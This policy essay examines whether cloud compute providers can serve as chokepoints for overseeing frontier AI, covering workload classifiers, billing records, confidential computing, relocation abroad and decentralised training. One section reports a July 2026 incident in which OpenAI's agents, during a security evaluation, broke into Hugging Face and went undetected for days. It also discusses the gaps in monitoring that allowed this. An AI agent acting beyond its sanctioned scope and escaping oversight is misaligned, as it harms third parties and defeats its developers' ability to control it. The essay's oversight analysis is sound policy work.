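Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are large training runs that the law requires someone to report. If its classifier mislabels 5% of the reportable jobs and 5% of the others, it would catch 9 or 10 of the reportable jobs but also flag about 500 of the other 9,990. Only about one alarm in 54 would be real. With the error rates from Rahman and Tajdari's baseline test, there would still be about 306 false alarms.

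Each false alarm costs money and may embarrass an innocent customer. If each investigation took two working days, 500 would keep four or five people busy for a year. Staff who find nothing wrong in case after case may also stop looking carefully.

Billing records can remove most of the problem. Suppose they show that 9,950 of the jobs used far too few chip-hours to reach the threshold. The provider can ignore those without classifying them. Of the remaining 50 jobs, 40 are not reportable, so a 5% error rate would produce about two false alarms. The classifier would be a good check on this short list, even though it was nearly useless for searching the whole cloud.

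Missed runs are harder to deal with. If the classifier has a 5% chance of missing each of the 10 reportable jobs, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 40% chance of missing at least one. Checking the same job again may not help, because a job that looks unusual in its first minute could look just as unusual for the next 90 days. For jobs this large, a provider should keep its other checks even when the classifier's result is reassuring. Heim and colleagues propose that the provider also ask the customer what the chips are for, and investigate further when the classifier is unsure.

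A provider can adjust how readily its classifier flags jobs. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator looking for hidden training would accept more false alarms to avoid missing anything, while a provider would probably prefer not to bother legitimate customers. A provider that owns shares in a customer has another reason to want fewer alarms. The regulator should therefore choose the setting, and test the classifier on jobs whose real nature it already knows.

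### What usage records leave out

A provider that could measure compute and classify workloads perfectly would still learn little about a customer's model. Two training runs could use the same number of chips for the same number of days, draw nearly the same power, and produce models with very different abilities because one was trained on better data. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is mostly inference, so in the provider's records it would look much like serving the model to users.

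A cloud company knows more about its customers' work when it runs the model as a service, because it handles the individual requests. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* reports that Microsoft has published nine-day datasets covering more than 44 million requests to language models on Azure. But even a complete record of traffic would not show what an agent was trying to do when it sent a request.

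The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools, is a useful test of what different records can show. OpenAI's agents were taking part in OpenAI's own security evaluation. The chips were doing authorised work for a known customer, and the problem was how the agents behaved.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days* relays a Reuters account of the break-in, based on people familiar with the investigation. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face was the first to make it public, announcing on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had hacked it. OpenAI employees found evidence in their own system logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and the two companies first discussed the incident around 20 July. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

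Other accounts give OpenAI's own investigation more credit. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* has a section on how the company detected and investigated the unexpected behaviour. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a presentation OpenAI gave in August. In Willison's timeline, OpenAI had already investigated internally when it contacted Hugging Face, and only then learned that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. None of these accounts reports that a compute provider noticed anything.

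The records that investigators found useful were much more detailed than billing or power data, and a compute provider does not ordinarily read them. Hugging Face combined logs from its own platform with the agent's logs from a code sandbox, an isolated place for running programs, and recovered about 17,600 actions, according to its own account, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. METR studied messages between the agents and, for one question, a sample of 30 step-by-step records of individual agents' actions, according to Shivam in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*.

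OpenAI had far better access than any provider and still reacted late. It missed several warning signs in the weeks before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). People familiar with its training told Reuters that it often runs many evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to monitor all the data. OpenAI asked two outside investigators, METR and Redwood, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates left out most of the period in which the warning signs appeared.

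To the provider, the evaluation would probably have looked like any other inference job. Its outside traffic might have been a clue, but only to someone who knew that the agents were supposed to be isolated. If a developer declared that certain machines should have no outside connections, a provider that controlled the network could raise an alarm if any of them made one. This would require no access to code or data, but it would not detect an agent that misused a permitted connection.

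### What confidential computing could add

Confidential computing relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that the data centre's operator cannot look into. Nvidia's H100 has one, and so do server processors from AMD and Intel.

When a program starts in the protected environment, the hardware can calculate its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The chip then uses a secret key to sign a statement containing the fingerprint. A provider or regulator can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of a program it has approved. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, it knows which program ran without seeing the model or the data.

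For example, a regulator could approve a program that tests whether models give dangerous answers about biology. The developer would run the program on its model inside the protected environment, and the regulator would receive a signed statement of the score and the model's fingerprint. The regulator could later ask the developer to prove that its released model had the same fingerprint. Heim and colleagues think similar methods might show whether a developer had used a particular dataset in training.

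The hardware has developed faster than these uses of it. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, cloud companies were increasingly offering confidential computing, but nobody had fully validated this kind of proof in commercial use. Mithril Security and OpenMined were developing software for private audits of models. Research on proving facts about training was less advanced. In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed a way to verify training data, but it required the developer to share sensitive information with whoever was checking. At that stage, a law could reasonably have funded trials of these proofs but could not have relied on them for compliance.

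Confidential computing would also work best alongside compute accounting. A signed statement covers only what a developer chose to run in the protected environment, and the developer might have trained another model on other chips. The provider could use its billing records to work out how much of the developer's computing the statements don't cover.

A signed result is also only as useful as the program that produced it. If the biology test is too easy, the hardware will confirm a meaningless score. Similarly, a developer could prove that its monitoring software ran throughout an evaluation of an agent, but the regulator would still need someone to test whether that software detects when an agent misbehaves.

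## Whether AI development can move out of the large providers' reach

A provider can check and cut off only the customers who stay with it, which is why Kraakman's test for gatekeepers includes whether a wrongdoer could go elsewhere. A frontier developer trying to avoid the large regulated providers could move its work to another country or to a smaller provider. It could also spread its training over many small sites, or wait until the same model needed less compute.

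### Where the chips are

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins published the first map of AI chips in public clouds. In October 2023, they listed every "cloud region" of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. A region is a group of linked data centres that a customer can select by location. They recorded which of five Nvidia chips each region offered and interviewed ten experts about the reasons for the pattern.

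The six companies had 187 regions in 39 countries, but only 101 regions, in 30 countries, offered any of the chips. Lehdonvirta and his co-authors sorted countries into three groups by the best chip available.

| Group | Countries | Best chips on offer | What a government could regulate through local data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | The United States, China and 15 others, including Japan, France and India | A100 (2020) or H100 (2023) | Training and deployment |
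| Compute South | 13, including Brazil, Indonesia and Switzerland | V100 (2017) | Mainly deployment |
| Compute Desert | All the rest | None | Neither |

China had 27 cloud regions with AI chips and the United States had 22, but most of the Chinese regions offered the V100 and none offered the H100. Of the nine regions with H100s, eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands.

The study counts regions, so one with a hundred chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. It leaves out Google's TPUs and private clusters, and it is three years old. The United Arab Emirates was in the Desert in 2023. By June 2026, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) ranked it the most attractive of ten countries for a new AI data centre, before accounting for the war in the region. The paper puts the American share of high-performance AI compute in 2025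 at about 75% and the European Union's at less than 5%.

The experts explain the pattern by how much delay matters to each kind of work. Users notice a delay when a voice assistant runs on another continent, so companies spread inference chips around the world. No user is waiting during training, so developers could usually send it to American data centres without losing much performance, and by the same reasoning they could send it elsewhere. Training happens mainly in the United States because the chips and power are there, and a country that had both could attract it.

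### What it would cost to leave

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre over twelve years. Its value depended most on how soon it could start running. A one-year delay would cost an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. They estimate that a major project takes about 24 months in the United States, 22 in the Emirates and 42 in Germany.

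These figures suggest that paperwork alone would drive few companies abroad. Even if one such site bore the whole $20 million a year assumed earlier for a provider's compliance programme, the total over twelve years would be $240 million, less than half the cost of a one-year delay. A rule that slowed projects down would be more likely to drive companies away. In the model, a three-month delay costs $178 million, so a regulator worried about displacement should focus most on how quickly it answers applications. The model relies on public data and many debatable assumptions, but the gap between the two kinds of cost is wide enough that it would remain even if the estimates were off by a good deal.

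A company with something to hide might accept a long delay. It would also need a location with enough chips, quick access to power and no similar rule.

### How far American law follows American companies

Moving a computing job abroad does not always take it away from an American provider. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used public sources to identify the operators of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total value. Among projects described as being for AI, the American-operated share was 56% by value. Under international law, a state can claim authority over its own companies' conduct in other countries as well as over anything on its territory.

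To estimate Washington's reach, Richardson and colleagues combined this with a figure for capacity on American soil:

54% + (46% × 48%) ≈ 76% of the world's computing capacity

The 54% covers hyperscale data centres of every kind. Using Phillips-Robins and colleagues' 75% for AI compute instead, with the same 56% for AI projects abroad, the answer would be 89%. Neither number is firm. Richardson's team used investment as a proxy for computing power, could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024 and had trouble finding Chinese projects.

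A legal claim over a data centre abroad is weaker than control, because the host country can object. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad, and governments have had to negotiate over the resulting conflicts. An American duty to report on a German customer's training run in Frankfurt would probably require similar negotiation. Even so, a developer that moved from Amazon's data centres in Indiana to its data centres in Germany would not escape a rule on Amazon.

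### Europe's reasons to depend less on American clouds

European governments are worried about American reach over their cloud services. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a bill proposed on 3 June, says that three non-European companies control more than 70% of Europe's cloud market, while European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The Commission fears that foreign laws could force these companies to hand over data, and that a foreign decision could interrupt their services. Reinier van Lanschot, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the bill, complained that "someone else can switch it off", as quoted in Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). The chokepoint proposal appeals to its supporters because of this same ability to cut off service.

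The bill has two main parts. One aims to triple Europe's data centre capacity in five to seven years by making data centres easier to build. The other would grade cloud services by how well they resist foreign control, and governments would choose a grade according to the risk. The table combines the requirements in Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* with those in Digital Magazin's *Cloud*.

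| Level | Main requirement | Share of public-sector use the Commission expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stays on infrastructure in the EU | 70% |
| 2 | Independence from outside countries, which must not be able to shut the service down | 20% |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with citizenship rules for staff | 9% |
| 4 | Full control of the supply chain, with no outside interference | 1% |

From level 2 upwards, an American order to cut off a customer is not supposed to take effect. At level 3, the European Commission could make an exception by recognising certain countries outside the EU, whose providers would then qualify under conditions, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*.

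None of this is law yet. Van Lanschot and his colleague presented their draft report on 11 November 2026, and Parliament still has not adopted a position. According to Mondaq, the target for final adoption is late 2027.

The bill also does little to give developers a place to train frontier models outside the large providers' reach. Its sovereignty levels apply mostly to what public bodies buy, and Digital Magazin reports that the draft does not restrict who may build the new data centres, so American companies could own much of the added capacity. If Europe has 5% of the world's AI compute and triples it while no other region adds any, it will have less than 14%. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in September that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology itself to gain the most from it. The EU does plan "AI gigafactories", very large sites originally meant for frontier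 models. Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) says the formal call for them opened on 30 July and is intended to raise 20 billion euros, or about 23 billion dollars. That is less than the estimated 39 billion dollars that Amazon's New Carlisle site alone cost.

A developer that did move to a European provider would still be subject to the EU's AI Act and would avoid only the American checks. Relocation hurts safety much more when the new host's rules are weaker than when they are merely different.

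Other governments have similar worries but limited means. Brookings (2026) finds concentrated chokepoints at every layer of AI, from minerals to talent, and recommends "managed interdependence", which means relying on several suppliers and trusted partners instead of seeking full independence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty. American companies have responded by selling "sovereign" services. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that these increase local control but often "reconfigure" a country's dependence. Most countries therefore seem more likely to bargain with American providers than to abandon them over the next few years, though frequent cut-offs for political reasons could change that.

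### China's separate industry

Chinese developers do not depend on American clouds because they can rent AI chips on a large scale from Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. In 2023 these providers relied on old Nvidia models and on A100s imported before the export controls, but Huawei also designs AI chips, with strong government support and a large home market. Reporting and safety duties on Western providers therefore affect Chinese developers only when they rent chips abroad.

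Western developers would have little reason to move to Chinese cloud providers. Advanced chips are scarcer in China, and Heim and colleagues note that a 2017 law requires Chinese companies to assist the country's intelligence work when told to. A frontier developer that moved would hand its model weights to a provider under that obligation.

A local operator in a country such as India, Taiwan, South Korea or South Africa would be a more plausible destination for AI development than a Chinese-run data centre in a third country. In Richardson's data, Chinese companies were the only identified operators, by value, in 8 countries, compared with 26 for American companies, and they ran almost none of the AI projects by value. In India, Taiwan, South Korea, South Africa and similar countries, the same team found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator.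 But every AI project whose chips the team could identify used American designs, so an operator beyond the reach of rules on American clouds may still be subject to rules on chip sales.

### Smaller providers

A developer can also change providers without crossing a border. If a law bound only Amazon, Microsoft and Google, every check would give customers a small reason to prefer Oracle or CoreWeave, which already host frontier developers. Even customers with nothing to hide might switch to get their chips a month sooner.

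A government can prevent developers from escaping the duty by moving to a smaller provider if it bases the duty on the size of the cluster. Executive Order 14110 did this by requiring reports on clusters that were capable of more than 10^20 operations a second and had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second. A developer that left Microsoft for a company a hundredth of its size would not escape the duty, because any site large enough for the job would be above the threshold. A small cloud that rents a few hundred chips to universities would have no new duties.

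However, Heim and colleagues point out that a threshold of 10^20 operations per second is too high to include every cluster that could train a frontier model. A site with half that capacity, or about 25,000 H100s, could perform 10^26 operations in about 140 days at a third of its peak 16-bit rate. A lower threshold would close this gap but cover more owners. The network-link criterion may also become outdated as developers learn to train across separate buildings. The November 2026 export rule's method of adding linked data centres together is more robust.

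No rule of this kind has been in force long enough to show whether customers would leave. OpenAI and Anthropic have added several providers since 2024, but they did so to get more chips, and the hyperscalers had no safety duty that customers might want to avoid.

### Why training has needed chips in one place

The export rule allows for training across linked sites, which used to be impractical. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips hold several copies of the model and combine their results after every step to keep the copies identical. They may do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

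Home internet connections are far too slow for decentralized training of large models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model with 671 billion parameters and an upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Each exchange of data between machines would take about eight days, and the 235,000 exchanges in the full training run would take around 5,000 years.

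Newer methods need far less communication. In DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for as many as 500 steps before the sites combine their results. This cuts traffic by a factor of 500 with only a small loss of quality. Sites can also shrink each message by sending less precise numbers or only the most important changes, and they can keep computing while a message is in transit.

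The savings come with a loss of efficiency that grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute. Epoch AI extrapolates this trend, very roughly, to 10,000 sites and estimates that the same result would take six times as many operations.

### Who would use distant sites

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two approaches that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation runs a job across several data centres belonging to it or its partners. In decentralised training, many independent people or companies contribute chips without a central body coordinating them.

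Frontier developers already train single models across several data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google did with Gemini 1.5. They do this mainly because electricity is easier to find in several places than in one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. A regulator would have to add up the computing power across sites, but large companies would still own the sites and could still switch them off.

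Decentralised training is the main challenge to the chokepoint argument, but so far it is small in scale. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on chips on several continents. The sites trained independently for 38 minutes, then spent 7 minutes exchanging results. Training took about 6 × 10^22 operations. The model performed about as well as a conventional one trained with similar compute, so the project was limited more by its lack of chips than by its method.

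By the end of December 2025, the largest decentralised pre-training runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of the total for the largest frontier models. Templar, the largest active network that Epoch AI found, performed about 9 × 10^17 operations a second. At that rate it would need three and a half years to reach 10^26 operations.

The computing power used in these projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If the largest run grew 20-fold again during 2026, it would now use about 10^25 operations, which is the EU's threshold and a tenth of California's. Epoch AI calculates that decentralised runs would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years if both trends held. It doubts that they will, because decentralised networks need people to supply the chips. Judging by volunteer science projects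 and the Bitcoin network, it thinks these networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, but are unlikely to match the frontier this decade.

Kryś and his co-authors also expect the hyperscalers to stay ahead, since they can adopt any useful new method themselves and can afford the fast memory that accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. This addresses the concern that frontier development will move out of large data centres, but a regulator could still lose control of models some way behind the frontier.

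Reinforcement learning may stop depending on a single site sooner than pre-training does, because distant machines can generate the answers the model learns from, using a version of it that is a few updates old. Prime Intellect used more than 800 contributing machines or sites to train INTELLECT-2, which had 32 billion parameters, and generating answers took four times as much compute as updating the weights. Although committed to decentralisation, the company then trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

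A fully decentralised network would also have no one to receive a stop order. If one contributor dropped out, the others would carry on. Kryś and colleagues reported in mid-2025 that no training network was fully decentralised yet, although some aim to be.

### When the same model needs less compute

The remaining way out of the large providers' reach is through better chips and training methods, which let a smaller data centre produce a capability that once took a giant one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes two effects of this. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given capability. The performance effect is that each developer gets more from its compute, so those with the most compute tend to reach new capabilities first.

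An invented example shows how the effects combine. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, and the compute needed for it halves every year. A developer limited to 10^25 operations could reproduce it after 3.3 years. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would by then be about 200 times larger than the one that first produced the capability, but the capability would still have spread to smaller developers. If the compute needed halved every six months instead, the smaller developer could do so after only 20 months.

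Rules on large data centres can therefore provide early warning only for as long as followers lag behind leaders. Lowering the compute threshold every year would extend the warning until the rules covered ordinary businesses.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, can shorten the lag abruptly because nobody has to repeat the training. A person who runs such a model on their own hardware also leaves no record with a cloud company. But running a model for one user is much easier than running it for millions. Kryś and colleagues argue that large-scale use still takes specialised chips, usually in centralised clusters, which most people cannot afford. Cloud providers could therefore still notice someone running many thousands of AI agents, but not someone using a model on their own hardware to get one good answer about a pathogen.

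How serious this is depends on how many months pass before an open-weight model matches the best closed one on a dangerous task, and how many more pass before it can run on equipment that a small group can buy. General benchmark scores are a poor measure of either delay, because a model can match another on school mathematics and still be much worse at laboratory work.

### Shared standards, with chips as the inducement

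Heim and colleagues expect AI development to move elsewhere if one country acts alone. They propose an international body to help governments share information and align their rules, modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Countries that fall short of the Task Force's standards risk losing easy access to the American banking system. Countries that fall short of the AI body's standards would risk losing access to advanced chips, which the United States and its allies largely control.

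This would work best against the first two routes. If every country that buys American chips applied the same duties above the same cluster size, a developer would gain little by moving from Texas to Malaysia, or from a hyperscaler to a specialist. It would do much less to limit volunteers who pool their computers or the use of a model that already runs on a desktop machine.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that while nearly all governments want to stop terrorist financing, some doubt that AI is dangerous and might offer lax rules to attract investment, much as Ireland used low taxes. They also note that the inducement could damage the American chip industry and works only while the United States and its partners lead in chips. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that a country with leverage in the AI supply chain may be able to use it only once before others find alternatives.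 That warning concerns scarce minerals and energy, but it applies equally to chips.

Washington's record is another obstacle. The AI Diffusion Rule offered countries chips in return for meeting security standards, but that offer collapsed within months, and the November 2026 rule uses chip access against Chinese companies. A government asked to join a safety scheme could reasonably wonder whether the terms would last and whether safety was the real purpose. *The Compute Coalition* proposes common transparency and incident-reporting standards among democracies, but its main aim is to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian rivals. A club with that aim could hardly persuade China to join, and China has the largest group of developers outside American reach.

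One suggestion from Heim and colleagues would ease the European objection. A provider would report on a foreign customer to that customer's own government, if it is an ally, and that government and the provider's would then exchange some of the information. Enforcement could work the same way, with a German authority ordering Microsoft to suspend a German developer. Germany would keep control over whether the developer loses access, and the developer would still be subject to oversight.

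### What evidence of displacement would settle the matter

To tell whether a rule drives AI development abroad, a government would need to know where training runs above its threshold took place before and after the rule began. Announcements of new data centres abroad are not enough, since companies also move for power, chips and customers. The evidence of displacement would be stronger if runs moved soon after the rule started, mainly to places without it, and even where power was slower to arrive. It would be especially strong if developers cancelled orders after a provider asked for identity documents and then placed similar orders elsewhere. Norway already requires data centre operators to register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads, so some of this information is practical to collect.

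A decentralised training run of 10^26 operations on independently owned machines would undermine the assumption that frontier work needs large providers if it produced a model close to the best of its year. The size of the run would not be enough on its own, because several years from now a run that large could produce a model far behind the leaders.

The export rule's licence deadline in February 2027 will be the first real test of relocation. Chinese customers of foreign data centres may lose their compute, rent it in the United States instead, or find operators who do not need American chips. They have more reason to move than domestic developers would have under a safety rule, so they will probably relocate more than those developers would. If even they cannot find enough chips elsewhere, safety regulators will have much less reason to worry about relocation.
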